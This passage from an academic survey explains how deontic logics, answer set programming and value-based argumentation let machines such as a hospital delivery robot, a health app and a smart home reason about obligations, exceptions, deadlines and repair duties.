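The restrictive default can cause harm, for example by leaving an injured person on the floor. It is a better choice when the machine can safely do nothing, like a parked robot waiting for instructions. A car on a motorway has no such fallback, because stopping is risky. A designer can also set different defaults for different kinds of action. The app might need express permission for anything irreversible, such as publishing a location, but not for sounding an alarm or asking a person for help.

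Under the restrictive default, the designer must also decide whether permission for an action covers the means of doing it. Permission to call the sister is useless if the app may not switch on the microphone. But a rule permitting whatever is necessary for a required or permitted action would go too far. Hansen's *Is there a Logic of Imperatives?* gives an example with commands. You must support your aged parents, and you can do so only by robbing somebody, so you must rob somebody. The inference is more plausible if it is limited to legal means, but as Hansen notes, the second premise is then no longer purely factual. The program therefore has to check the means against the norms before it extends the permission to them.

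### Deadlines and duties that persist

A reasoner also has to determine when a duty starts, when it ends and whether it has been violated. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (Governatori, 2014) distinguishes maintenance obligations, which must hold at every moment while they are in force, from achievement obligations, which must be met at least once. "Keep the readings encrypted" is a maintenance obligation, so a single lapse violates it. "Send the doctor a summary" is an achievement obligation. Without a deadline, the app could put it off forever, and nobody could prove a violation from its logs.

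Dignum, Broersen and colleagues, in *Meeting the Deadline*, describe three things that can happen to a duty at its deadline:

- It lapses. There is no point in submitting a paper after a conference's deadline.
- It persists. Someone who has not paid a traffic fine by the end of the month still has to pay it.
- It recurs. A mortgage payment is due every month.

The reasoner also needs a rule for duties whose cause has disappeared. Suppose a dangerous reading at 8 p.m. obliges the app to alert a nurse, and the next reading, at 8:05, is normal. If the app works out its duties only from the latest reading, it will drop the alert. With a persistence rule, the duty remains until the app has sent the alert or another norm cancels it.

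Deadlines are hard to define in logic. Dignum and colleagues start with a simple definition, under which an agent is obliged to achieve p before a deadline if, in every possible future, reaching the deadline without having achieved p is a violation. But if the agent will achieve p before the deadline in every future, the definition is automatically satisfied and the agent counts as obliged.

The amended definition requires that the deadline actually arrive and that a violation occur if and only if the agent misses it. This rules out violations before the deadline or after a timely action. However, an app that is certain to save a backup before midnight, and never violates anything, also satisfies the definition, so it would still count as obliged to save the backup. A designer can avoid this by storing the norms explicitly instead of inferring duties from the pattern of violations.

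Somebody must also decide whether a duty is met when another person does the work. Dignum and colleagues mention an author who fails to write the introduction to a paper, and a co-author writes it instead. The duty is met if it required only that the paper have an introduction, but not if it required that particular author to write it. For the app, it is probably enough that the nurse learns of the reading in time, whoever tells her.

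Each violation of a recurring duty needs its own record. If a tenant misses the rent in March and in April, paying once should clear only one of the two violations. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) labels each violation with the time it occurred and represents whether someone has repaired or punished it. Dignum and colleagues warn that separate labels can hide a conflict between norms. If one norm requires a researcher to pay a conference fee and a later one forbids paying for any conference, unrelated violation labels do not show that the norms conflict.

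### Duties to repair

Contracts often specify fallbacks. In an example from Governatori and colleagues, a customer must pay an invoice within 7 days, or else pay 5% interest, or failing that 10% interest. Suppose the customer pays with 10% interest. If a program stores these duties as three separate rules, it finds two violations. If it stores them as one rule with an ordered chain of duties, it finds that the customer has complied, though to a lower degree than if they had paid on time.

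The chain suits a contract in which both sides accept late payment with interest. It is a poor model for a speeding fine, because a machine could treat the fine as the price of driving fast. A designer who uses chains should therefore not count the fallback as acceptable while the machine can still meet the first duty.

A compensated violation is also different from a permission. Governatori (2014) shows this with a fictional privacy act:

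1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected information before accessing it is a defence.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

A company without a court order collects both personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying it makes up for the violation of collecting it, but the company never had permission to collect personal information. The company has therefore also violated the rule on medical information, and the act does not excuse that violation.

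The repair rule must apply only when the collection was a violation. Otherwise, a company with a court order would also have to destroy what it had lawfully collected.

Governatori uses the act to argue against expressing norms in temporal logic, which describes sequences of states with operators such as "always" and "eventually". If "permitted" is translated as "eventually happens", the illegal collection makes the formula for permission true, and the medical collection also counts as permitted. Alechina (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replies that this shows only that the translation is wrong. The designer can instead specify directly which situations are violations. One is collecting personal information without a court order and not destroying it, and another is collecting medical information without a court order. Alechina's version gives the right result for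 the company because the designer has already worked out the exceptions and repairs by hand, which becomes harder as the number of norms grows.

The table lists the inferences that each problem requires and those that a reasoner should refuse.

| Problem | Inference to make | Inference to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has broken a duty | Apply the repair duty once the breach is out of the machine's control | Deriving a duty from the machine's own plan to break a norm |
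| The broken duty is still in force | Record the breach alongside the repair duty | Merging the two into one duty |
| Two duties conflict | Combine compatible duties first, then draw consequences | Deriving unrelated duties from the conflict |
| A norm has an exception | Withdraw the conclusion when a rule with higher priority applies | Treating a repair rule as an exception |
| No norm applies | Use the default for that kind of action | Treating an unresolved conflict as silence |
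| A deadline passes | Record a dated violation, then end, keep or renew the duty | Dropping a duty because its cause has gone |
| Someone has made up for a breach | Count the result as second best | Treating the breach as permitted |

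## Logical systems that encode norms for machines

Several formal languages let a designer write down norms with exceptions and repair duties, and have a program draw the conclusions. A small set of norms for a hospital delivery robot shows how they differ:

1. The robot must not enter the ward.
2. If it enters the ward, it must announce itself.
3. In an emergency it may enter the ward, and this permission overrides the ban.

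On an ordinary day, the robot is banned from the ward and has nothing to announce while it stays outside. If it enters anyway, it breaks the ban and must announce itself. If it enters in an emergency, it does nothing wrong, but the three sentences do not settle whether it must announce itself. The second sentence could mean that anyone who enters must announce themselves, or that the announcement makes up for entering without permission.

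### Defeasible deontic logic

The logic that Governatori and colleagues used for the park and the U-turn is called defeasible deontic logic. Its input consists of facts about the situation, rules, and a superiority relation, which lists the rules that win against others in a conflict. There are three kinds of rule:

- The conclusion of a strict rule always follows from its conditions. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, uses strict rules for constitutive norms that hold without exception.
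- A defeasible rule allows exceptions. Its arrow is ⇒O if it introduces an obligation and ⇒P if it introduces a permission.
- A defeater, like the U-turn sign, only blocks a conclusion.

The operator ⊗ joins duties into a chain like the one for late payment. In "a ⊗ b", a is obligatory, and b becomes obligatory once a is broken. With this operator, the robot's norms need only two rules:

- r1: ⇒O ¬enter ⊗ announce
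- r2: emergency ⇒P enter
- r2 > r1 (the permission is stronger)

If an obligation is not already given as a fact, the reasoner has to prove it. To prove that q is obligatory, it must establish three things:

1. No given fact excludes the obligation, as a given permission to do the opposite would.
2. Some obligation rule for q applies. All its conditions must hold. If q comes later in a ⊗ chain, every earlier duty in the chain must also be in force and broken.
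3. Every rule for the opposite of q either does not apply or loses to a stronger rule for q that does. Only an obligation rule can beat a permission or a defeater.

The conditions for permission are similar, except that only obligation rules for the opposite count against it. A permission to enter and a permission to stay out can therefore both hold. The reasoner can also prove that something is not obligatory by showing that the conditions for the obligation fail.

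For the robot outside the ward, the only fact is ¬enter. Rule r1 applies because it has no conditions, and rule r2 does not apply because there is no emergency. The ban is therefore proved. The duty to announce cannot be proved because the robot has kept the ban.

When the robot has entered on an ordinary day, the fact is "enter". The reasoner proves the ban as before. The first duty in r1 is now in force and broken, so the robot must announce itself.

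In the emergency, r2 applies and no obligation rule is stronger, so the reasoner cannot prove the ban. It can prove the permission because r1 is the only opposing rule and r2 overrides it. The duty to announce arises only when the ban is violated, and since no ban is in force, there is no such duty.

Now suppose the designer splits r1 into two rules:

- r1: ⇒O ¬enter
- r3: enter ⇒O announce

Rule r3 depends only on whether the robot has entered, so the emergency makes no difference to it.

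| Situation | Ban on entering | Permission to enter | Must it announce itself? (repair clause) | Must it announce itself? (separate rule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside, no emergency | in force, kept | no | no | no |
| Entered, no emergency | in force, broken | no | yes | yes |
| Entered, emergency | not in force | yes | no | yes |

A designer who tested the robot only on ordinary days would not notice the difference. The right version depends on what the announcement is for. If it warns nurses that a machine is moving among the beds, the separate rule is right, because they need the warning in an emergency too. The repair clause is right if the announcement is a kind of apology for trespassing.

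Two small omissions can also change the verdicts. If the designer forgets to rank r2 above r1, an emergency still blocks the ban, but the reasoner can no longer prove the permission to enter. Entering is then only weakly permitted, so the robot would stay outside under a restrictive default. The second omission occurs if the robot's software does not report "not entered". Governatori and colleagues' definition treats a duty as broken unless the facts establish that it has been met, so the repair clause then requires the robot to announce itself in the corridor.

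Governatori and colleagues prove that the logic never makes an action both obligatory and forbidden, provided that the given facts contain no such clash and the superiority relation has no cycles. It also runs fast, in time proportional to the size of the rule set. The tradeoff is a simple language in which rules can use only single statements and their negations, and the logic does not extend a duty to everything it entails. This avoids Ross's paradox, but the designer has to write a rule for every derived duty that the robot needs.

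### A test on a simulated robot arm

*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) uses the logic to control a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells. The rules resemble those for the ward. The centre cell is forbidden, a green sign permits it, and a repair clause requires the arm to push the cube out if it has gone in. A repair clause is the right choice here because a separate rule, "if the cube is in the centre, push it out", would make the arm undo a move that the sign had just allowed.

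Waldner and colleagues also use unresolved conflicts. A red sign makes it obligatory for the cube to be in the centre, while the general ban forbids this, and neither rule is stronger. As in the park example, the logic then treats both options as weakly permitted. Another rule makes it obligatory to stop moving when both are weakly permitted.

One version of the planner discarded every move it predicted would break the rules. No part of the cube entered an illegal cell in 64.7% of its 400 runs, 5.9 times the rate of the same planner without the rules. It reached its goal in 66.2% of runs, while the planner without rules almost always did. A planner with exact information about the cube's position kept to the rules 93% of the time, so most failures came from wrong facts rather than the logic. The repair clause was triggered 129 times, including 68 times when the cube was not in the centre.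 Adding a safety margin around the cube raised compliance from 64.7% to 88.7%.

In a second experiment, the researchers switched off the sign's permission during each run and added a rule requiring the cube to return to its starting cell. The cube was in the centre at that moment in 152 of the 400 runs, and in 112 of those it had been there with permission. The repair clause then came into force, with no need for a special rule about withdrawn permissions, and in 114 of the 152 runs the cube was back in a legal cell by the next step.

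### Input/output logic

David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced input/output logic in 2000. It treats a norm as a pair (a, x), read as "given a, it ought to be that x". The pair is neither true nor false. The logic takes facts as input and uses such pairs to produce obligations as output.

*A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (Steen, 2025) shows why the way a norm is written matters when someone breaks it. If a designer writes the ban on killing as an ordinary statement, "nobody kills", the fact that someone has killed contradicts it. If the designer instead writes the ban as a pair of a condition and an obligation, the logic still derives the obligation not to kill, and the fact that someone has killed stays among the inputs.

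The logic has four main output operations:

| Operation | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple-minded | Applies each norm whose condition follows from the facts, and adds the logical consequences of the results | The robot has entered, so it must announce itself |
| Basic | Also reasons by cases | There is a fire or a flood, and either requires a call to the front desk, so the robot must call |
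| Reusable | Also feeds obligations back in as if they were facts | The robot must announce itself, and an announcement must include its number, so it must give its number |
| Basic reusable | Does both | See below |

Steen illustrates the last operation with parking. If you park, you ought to get a ticket or a fine. If you get a ticket, you ought to pay it, and the same goes for a fine. The program can conclude that you ought to pay only with the basic reusable operation, which both feeds "a ticket or a fine" back in as input and considers each case.

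Reusing obligations is a form of deontic detachment and shares its risks. Suppose the robot's norms are (⊤, ¬enter) and (enter, announce), where ⊤ is a condition that always holds. If the robot has entered, simple-minded output contains the duties to stay out and to announce itself. Reusable output also adds ¬enter to the input, which already contains enter. Every statement follows from this contradiction, so the condition of every norm is met. A norm that requires evacuation in a fire, for example, would apply even though there is no fire.

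Makinson and van der Torre added constraints in 2001 to prevent this. The program removes just enough norms to make the output consistent with a list of constraints, usually the facts themselves. If the robot has already entered, the program has to remove the ban but keeps the duty to announce. Steen notes that a violated obligation may still be in force in principle even though it does not appear in this output. The robot gets usable advice, but a designer who wants a record of violations must compute it separately. Defeasible deontic logic, by contrast, keeps the broken ban among its conclusions.

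Steen's pairs express only obligations, so the designer has to encode the emergency permission as a condition on the ban, (¬emergency, ¬enter). When the robot enters in an emergency, the ban does not apply but the pair (enter, announce) does, so the robot must still announce, as it must under the separate rule. To get the same result as the repair clause, the designer must also make the announcement pair conditional on there being no emergency. A drawback of this workaround is that the ban applies only if the robot's facts include that there is no emergency. If the facts do not mention emergencies, nothing keeps the robot out of the ward, whereas in defeasible deontic logic the ban would still apply.

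The designer could instead write the permission as a duty, (emergency, enter), that conflicts with the general ban. When an emergency begins and the robot is still outside, the program finds two largest consistent sets of norms, one containing the ban and the other containing the duty to enter. Credulous output collects everything that either set produces, including both conflicting duties. Skeptical output keeps only what both sets produce. With reusable output, that is a duty to stay out or announce itself, a sensible instruction that the designer never wrote. If the designer ranks the emergency duty above the ban, the program selects the second set, but every delivery robot then has a duty to enter the ward in an emergency.

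Steen's program *rio* computes these outputs by turning the task into problems for standard logic solvers. It produces a finite list from which all the obligations follow, whereas earlier methods could only check whether a given statement was obligatory. A robot in a new situation can therefore find its obligations without first having to choose which statements to check.

Steen tested *rio* on a dispute between courts. In 2020 Germany's constitutional court refused to follow a European Court of Justice ruling on bond purchases, because it thought the European court had left out a required step. Norms taken from both sides produce a contradiction without constraints, but with constraints *rio* finds three largest consistent sets. One matches the European court's view and two match the German court's. Of those two, one keeps the general duty to follow European rulings, and the other keeps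 the duty not to follow a ruling that exceeds the European court's powers. Under all three sets, the European court had to assess proportionality and had to interpret the law without applying it.

Unlike the simple rules of defeasible deontic logic, the pairs can contain "and", "or" and "not" in any combination. Their output also includes all logical consequences, so Ross's paradox returns. The knowledge base DAPRECO applies the approach to real legislation. It encodes much of the EU's data protection regulation in a richer version of the logic that can refer to individual people and objects, but *rio* cannot yet handle this version. Parent also links the approach to the rankings of better and worse worlds by embedding his logic for the asparagus example in input/output logic with constraints.

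### Answer set programming

In answer set programming, a designer describes what counts as a solution and a general-purpose solver finds the solutions, which are called answer sets. Cabalar and Moar's *deolingo* gives an example of a rule: the light is on if the power is on and there is no evidence that the bulb is broken. If such evidence is added, the conclusion no longer follows. This makes answer set programming suitable for norms with exceptions.

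*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) uses answer set programming (ASP) to handle the standard paradoxes of deontic logic. The program generates candidate solutions that specify, for each action, whether it is obligatory, whether it is forbidden and whether the agent does it. Hard rules discard any candidate in which an action is both obligatory and forbidden, or in which the agent breaks a duty that the candidate contains.

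The norms are weak constraints, which the solver may break for a penalty. Each has a weight and a level. The solver compares total penalties in lexicographic order, starting with the highest level. A norm that makes an action obligatory penalizes any guess that lacks this obligation. At the lowest level, every obligation or prohibition carries a penalty of 1, so that the solver does not add one without a reason.

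Suppose the robot is at the door on an ordinary day. Its two norms impose a penalty of 1 at level 2 if the ban is missing, and another 1 if the robot enters and the duty to announce is missing.

| What the robot does | Norms in the answer set | Cost at level 2 | Cost at level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | ban on entering | 0 | 1 |
| Stays out | none | 1 | 0 |
| Enters and announces itself | duty to announce | 1 | 1 |
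| Enters | none | 2 | 0 |

The solver selects the first row. If the robot is already inside, only the last two rows remain, and the solver selects the one with the announcement. The violation then appears only as a penalty, because the hard rules exclude any answer set containing a ban that the robot has broken.

For the emergency, the designer adds an exception to the ban, so that entering no longer incurs the ban's penalty. If the announcement is a separate duty, however, the best answer set still keeps the robot outside. Staying out incurs no penalty at either level, while entering brings a duty to announce, which carries a penalty of 1 at level 1. If the designer treats only the actions in the best answer sets as acceptable, the robot never uses its permission to enter. To avoid this, the program can test each action separately and compare only the penalties at level 2.

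If the emergency also removes the duty to announce, entering and staying out are equally good. Hatschka and colleagues treat Prakken and Sergot's cottage example the same way, so a fence by the sea is allowed and need not be white.

Levels can also settle conflicts between duties. When a promised meal with a friend conflicts with a child's emergency, the duty to the child is at a higher level, so it takes priority however many such promises there are. If several small duties together should be able to outweigh a large one, the designer puts them all at the same level and adjusts the weights. As in defeasible deontic logic, Ross's paradox does not arise.

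Hatschka and colleagues tested the method on a version of the video game Pac-Man with a ban on eating the blue ghost. In 1,000 games, the player ate an average of 0.001 blue ghosts per game, compared with 0.01 in earlier work that used defeasible deontic logic. It won slightly fewer games (90.6% instead of 94%), probably because avoiding the ghost took priority over winning. One weakness is that the solver has no information about which moves lead to eating a ghost, so they had to forbid moves separately for each relative position of the player and the ghost. They expect similar trouble with duties such as keeping a child dry, which can require action in advance.

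### Deontic operators inside the solver

Hatschka and colleagues build obligations out of ordinary program rules and penalties. Cabalar and Moar's *deolingo* adds obligation, prohibition and permission to the programming language itself. The robot's norms then take one line each:

- Entering is forbidden by default.
- Announcing is obligatory if the robot has violated a prohibition on entering.
- Entering is permitted if there is an emergency.

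"Violated a prohibition" is a built-in operator, so the second line is a repair clause, and an emergency removes the duty to announce. To write a separate rule instead, the designer replaces this condition with the fact that the robot has entered. Readers can therefore easily see in the program text which of the two readings the designer chose.

The underlying logic, which Cabalar, Ciabattoni and van der Torre describe in *Deontic Equilibrium Logic with eXplicit negation*, lets an answer set contain both the ban and the fact that the robot has broken it. It also weakens the rule that nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden. If the facts do not yet show what the robot does, such a conflict leaves the program with no answer set. Once the robot has acted, it has met one duty and broken the other, and the program can record both. In a large set of norms, it may be hard to find out why there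 is no answer set, so *deolingo* has an option that lists the conflicting duties. It can also explain its conclusions using sentences that the designer has attached to the rules, such as "Entering is permitted because there is an emergency."

Answer set solvers can also run defeasible deontic logic. *An ASP Implementation of Defeasible Deontic Logic* (Governatori, 2024) encodes the logic as an answer set program, and Waldner and colleagues used this encoding for their robot arm. A designer can therefore keep the logic's proof conditions and still use standard solvers.

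A broader use of answer set programming is to compare ethical theories. In *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (2017), Fiona Berreby, Gauvain Bourgne and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia divide the reasoning among modules. One module simulates the events that follow an action, and another identifies which of them the action caused. A "model of the good" evaluates those events, for example by the rights they affect. A "model of the right" then applies a principle, such as a form of utilitarianism or a code of conduct, to determine whether the action is permissible.

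The hospital could keep the modules that describe the ward and replace only the principle. A strict code might keep the robot out, while a principle that minimises harm might let it in to deliver a drug that a patient urgently needs. But the designer has to supply much more than three norms, including a causal model of what each action does, and errors in that model can make the answers wrong.

### LogiKEy: many logics in one prover

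Each of these systems has its own rules of inference, and a designer may not know in advance which rules suit a set of norms. LogiKEy, which Christoph Benzmüller, Xavier Parent and Leendert van der Torre presented in 2020, lets the designer try several logics with the same tools.

A designer can translate a deontic logic into higher-order logic, a very expressive language for making statements about functions and properties as well as objects. A statement such as "the robot enters" becomes a function that is true or false at each possible world. "It is obligatory that p" becomes a function that is true at a world if p is true in all the worlds that are ideal relative to it. These definitions turn every formula of standard deontic logic into a formula of higher-order logic, which existing theorem provers can work on. To switch to another deontic logic, the designer changes the definition of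 obligation and rewrites any norms that need a different form in the new logic.

*Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) describes how this works in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Its Sledgehammer tool searches for proofs, and its Nitpick tool searches for models, which are small examples in which all the given statements are true. If Nitpick finds a model in which the norms hold and a supposed conclusion is false, the conclusion does not follow from the norms.

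In standard deontic logic, the robot's norms fail this kind of test. The ban makes it obligatory not to enter. In an emergency, the permission means that it is not obligatory not to enter. The two statements contradict each other, so there is no model with an emergency in it. The designer can write the exception into the ban, or try dyadic deontic logic, where the three norms are consistent. Take these worlds, from best to worst:

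1. There is no emergency, and the robot stays out.
2. There is no emergency, and the robot enters and announces itself.
3. There is an emergency, and the robot enters silently.
4. There is an emergency, and the robot stays out.

The robot stays out in the best world overall, announces itself in the best world where it enters, and enters in the best world where there is an emergency, so all three norms hold. But the third of these worlds is also the best one with both an emergency and an entry, and the robot is silent in it, so the robot has no duty to announce itself when it enters in an emergency. If the robot announces itself in that world instead, the norms still hold and it does have that duty. The logic, like the English sentences, therefore leaves open whether the robot must announce itself when it enters in an emergency. A designer can use a model finder to discover this before anyone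 builds the robot.

The norms also imply that there ought to be no emergency, by the same reasoning that made it obligatory not to be served asparagus. This conclusion happens to be reasonable in a hospital.

*Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* applies LogiKEy to parts of the EU's AI Act, especially its article on prohibited AI systems. Standard deontic logic was enough to represent that article's paragraphs, and both tools reasoned about them correctly. The work also added a logic of time, action and obligation, which can express who has a duty to bring something about. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) uses the method in logic teaching.

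One drawback of this flexibility is that no program can decide every question in higher-order logic, so a prover may run out of time without finding either a proof or a model. The method also needs a suitable translation for each logic. Steen points out that for input/output logic, such translations exist for only two of the four main operations, and for none of the versions with constraints. LogiKEy is therefore most useful while a designer is still writing and testing norms, whereas a robot at the door of a ward needs a simpler reasoner that is sure to finish.

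### Adding belief and intention

All the encodings so far take the facts as given, but the robot's information might come from a faulty alarm. If the robot enters because it believes there is an emergency, a single run of defeasible deontic logic can either treat the emergency as a fact and permit the entry, or leave it out and report a violation, but not both.

The deontic cognitive event calculus, developed by Selmer Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and others, can represent both what is true and what the robot believes. It combines a theory of events and their effects over time with operators for what an agent perceives, knows, believes, says, intends and ought to do. An obligation specifies the agent, the time, the condition and the action. The ban on entering becomes "at time t, if there is no emergency, the robot ought not to enter the ward". An auditor could then prove both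 that the robot broke this norm and that it believed it had permission.

The calculus can also express the purpose of the announcement. If the aim is for the nurse to know that the robot is in the ward, the designer can make the nurse's knowledge part of the obligation, so that an announcement in an empty corridor would not fulfil it. Simpler systems can use "the nurse knows" as a label for a fact, but they have no general rules about what follows when someone knows something.

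One of its inference rules connects obligation to intention. If an agent believes that a condition holds, has a duty to act under that condition, and believes that it has this duty, a prover can infer that the agent intends the action and knows of this intention. The rule is too optimistic as a description of people, who often fail to intend what they know they should do. For a machine, it is a design requirement, and engineers still have to ensure that the software controlling the robot's motors carries out the intended action.

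Intention also matters for the doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes harm that an agent intends from harm that it only foresees. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord formalised this doctrine in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017). Roughly, an action that does both good and harm is permissible under four conditions:

- The action is not forbidden in itself.
- The good outweighs the harm by a large enough margin.
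- The agent intends the good effects and none of the harmful ones.
- The harm is not a means to the good.

The robot might wake a patient while bringing a drug to someone in the next bed. It foresees the noise but does not need it to make the delivery, so the doctrine may allow the delivery. If the robot instead sounds a siren to wake the patient so that a nurse will come and open a door, the harm is a means to its goal, and the doctrine rules this out. A system that records only actions and outcomes could not draw this distinction.

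The three norms don't contain enough information to reach any of these verdicts. The designer also has to specify how much good and harm each effect does, and what the robot believes and intends. Intentions are easiest to identify when the robot has an explicit plan that lists its goals and the steps towards them, and much harder when a trained neural network chooses its actions.

The calculus also allows statements about all agents, objects and times, so no program can be guaranteed to settle every question expressed in it. A prover may keep searching while the patient waits, so the designer has to set a time limit and decide what the robot does if the prover has not found an answer by then.

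## Using values to settle conflicts between norms

Some conflicts remain after a designer has written the norms and chosen a logic. For example, the clinic's rule that the health app must alert the nurse to a dangerous reading may clash with the consent norm when nobody has ranked the two. The rule serves health and the consent norm serves privacy, so the app can choose between them using a judgement about which value matters more. Values can also provide a reason not to follow a norm that conflicts with no other norm, when obeying it would defeat its purpose.

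### Arguments that promote values

Bench-Capon (2003), in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, extends Phan Minh Dung's 1995 theory of argumentation. Dung's theory represents only which arguments attack which, not their content. A set of arguments can be accepted together if no member attacks another and the set attacks every outside argument that attacks a member. Bench-Capon attaches to each argument the value it promotes and adds a ranking of the values, which he calls an audience. An attack fails if its target promotes a higher-ranked value than the attacker does. It succeeds if both promote the same value or if neither value is ranked above the other.

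His simplest example has three abstract arguments and two values. The health app can supply the content:

- A: Alerting the nurse would share a reading without the user's consent. (privacy)
- B: The reading is dangerously high, so the app should alert the nurse, who will phone the user. (health)
- C: The app should stay silent until morning, because the user needs sleep. (health)

A attacks B. B attacks C, because sleep can wait and the reading cannot.

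| Ranking | A's attack on B | B's attack on C | Arguments that stand | What the app does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy above health | succeeds | has no effect, since B has fallen | A and C | stays silent |
| Health above privacy | fails | succeeds | A and B | alerts the nurse |

Argument A holds under both rankings, so when health ranks highest, the app can still record in its log that it shared the reading without consent, and why.

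A program computes the result by deleting the failed attacks and accepting every argument that is no longer attacked. It then removes the arguments that the accepted ones attack, and repeats the process. The number of steps grows in proportion to the number of attacks, which suits a machine with little time. Bench-Capon proves that this produces exactly one non-empty set of accepted arguments, provided that no circle of attacks consists entirely of arguments promoting the same value. If C also attacked B, the two health arguments would form such a circle, and with health ranked highest, the ranking would not settle which to accept. Bench-Capon regards these circles as a sign of flawed reasoning, but they can also arise when two treatments both serve health and exclude each other.

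Some conclusions hold however the values are ranked. In a case that Bench-Capon takes from legal philosophy, a diabetic named Hal loses his insulin through no fault of his own. Close to a coma, he enters the house of Carla, who is also diabetic, and uses some of her insulin while she is out. One argument, based on life, is that people may use others' property to save themselves. A second, based on property, attacks the first because taking the insulin infringes Carla's rights. A third, also based on property, attacks the second because Hal does not infringe her rights if he compensates her. If life ranks higher, the second argument's attack fails. If property ranks higher, the third argument defeats the second. So under either ranking, Hal may take the insulin but must pay for it.

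A fourth argument, that nobody should die because they are too poor to pay, attacks the duty to compensate. Hal may still take the insulin, but the duty to compensate now holds only if property ranks above life.

Someone might also object that Hal put Carla's life at risk. If he checked that she had plenty of insulin, that fact defeats the objection. Bench-Capon places facts above all values for every audience, so that nobody can dismiss evidence by preferring a value to it.

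Before release, a designer can run the program under every possible ranking of the values to see which verdicts change. Four values have 24 rankings, which are easy to check, but eight have 40,320. Bench-Capon expects most disputes to involve only a few values.

### When to break a norm, and how

Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, apply value-based reasoning to norms that fail in a particular case. In their example, bollards enforce a ban on vehicles in a park to keep people there safe. If someone in the park has a heart attack, the bollards also keep out the ambulance, so the ban makes that person less safe. Software that deletes forbidden actions from an agent's options has the same defect. Penalties for breaking a norm can make things worse by making the right action less attractive.

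Bench-Capon and Modgil follow the philosopher R. M. Hare in treating norms as the stored results of earlier moral thinking. An agent should usually apply them. When compliance would damage the underlying values, the agent should return to those values and then compare the different ways of breaking the norm.

The main example is the British rule that drivers keep to the left. A parked car blocks the lane. The relevant values are the progress and safety of both drivers and the safety of pedestrians.

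| What the car does | Keeps the rule? | If another car is approaching | If the road is clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues or slows down | yes | hits the parked car | hits the parked car |
| Stops | yes | safe, but makes no progress | safe, but makes no progress |
| Moves to the right-hand lane | no | risks a head-on collision | passes safely |
| Mounts the pavement | no | endangers any pedestrians | endangers any pedestrians |

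When another car is approaching, most people would stop. When the road is clear, moving to the right is better than either stopping or mounting the pavement. The values settle both whether to break the rule and how. A lawyer might call this an exception rather than a violation, and Bench-Capon and Modgil allow for that. Once an agent has worked out such a case, the case's main features can become a new exception to the norm, so next time the agent only has to look it up.

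Their method records whether an action promotes or demotes a value, but not by how much. If safety outranks progress and the ranking is taken literally, even a tiny risk of a collision would keep the car behind the obstacle indefinitely. They suggest calculating expected values when outcomes are uncertain, and leave the degree to which an action promotes a value to future work.

Some cases have more than one justifiable answer. Bench-Capon and Modgil imagine an ant that has promised to pay a grasshopper for a summer of entertainment, and then the harvest fails. The ant will starve if it pays, and the grasshopper will starve if it doesn't. They think the ant could justify either choice, depending on whether it ranks justice above its own life.

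### Several stakeholders, one recommendation

A machine in a family home has to take account of several parties who may rank values differently. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, propose an advisor for such machines, named after the cricket who serves as Pinocchio's conscience. Each stakeholder supplies norms labelled with values, and may add further arguments. In their example, a smart home detects that a teenager is smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. It can do nothing, tell the parents, or tell the police as well. Five arguments bear on the choice:

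- The parents: this is bad behaviour, so the home should alert the parents, and once they know, it should not alert the police. (health, responsibility, autonomy)
- The manufacturer: the company should do good to its customers, so the home should not report them unless the law requires it. (good to consumers, privacy)
- The law: a minor's smoking is illegal, and the home should alert the police to illegal behaviour. (health, legality)
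- The teenager: if the marijuana is medical, smoking it does not show that anything illegal has happened.
- The sensors: the smoking is recreational.

The sensor evidence defeats the teenager's argument. If the evidence had shown a medical purpose, the law's argument would have failed regardless of anyone's values. As things are, two sets of arguments can stand, one containing the law's argument and the other the parents' and the manufacturer's.

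To choose between the sets, Liao and colleagues assume a ranking of values: legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers, health. They try two rules from the literature for comparing groups of values. Under the "democratic" rule, a first group is at least as good as a second if, for each value in the second, the first has one that ranks at least as high. Under the "elitist" rule, the first group is at least as good if every value in it ranks at least as high as one particular value in the second.

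When the ranking is complete, the democratic rule amounts to comparing the highest value in each group, and the elitist rule to comparing the lowest. Legality outranks responsibility, so the democratic rule selects alerting the police. Health is the lowest value in both groups, so the elitist rule leaves a tie. Despite its name, the democratic rule doesn't count stakeholders or values, so legality prevails even though the parents and the manufacturer both oppose calling the police and together cite responsibility, privacy and autonomy.

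A later version, by Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, does without a fixed ranking of values or stakeholders, because the parties may not agree on one. If every stakeholder's norms recommend the same option, the advisor returns it. Otherwise it tries three steps in order:

1. It puts the stakeholders' arguments together and checks whether their attacks on one another already settle the matter.
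2. It merges the norms themselves, so that one stakeholder's norm can supply a premise for another's.
3. If the conflict remains, it applies rules about which stakeholder takes precedence in this context.

In the example of a smart speaker sold in Norway, the second step yields a duty for the manufacturer that neither its own norms nor the legal norms yield alone. Under the manufacturer's norms, a company registered in Norway counts as doing business there. The legal norms require companies doing business there to comply with the EU's data protection regulation. Combined, they require the manufacturer to comply. This duty conflicts with another of the manufacturer's norms, under which the speaker collects data without permission when it detects a serious danger.

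If ties remain after all three steps, the advisor has more than one recommendation. It can still explain each one by tracing which arguments defeat the objections to it. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) uses such advisors to supervise a learning agent.

### Reasons as prioritised defaults

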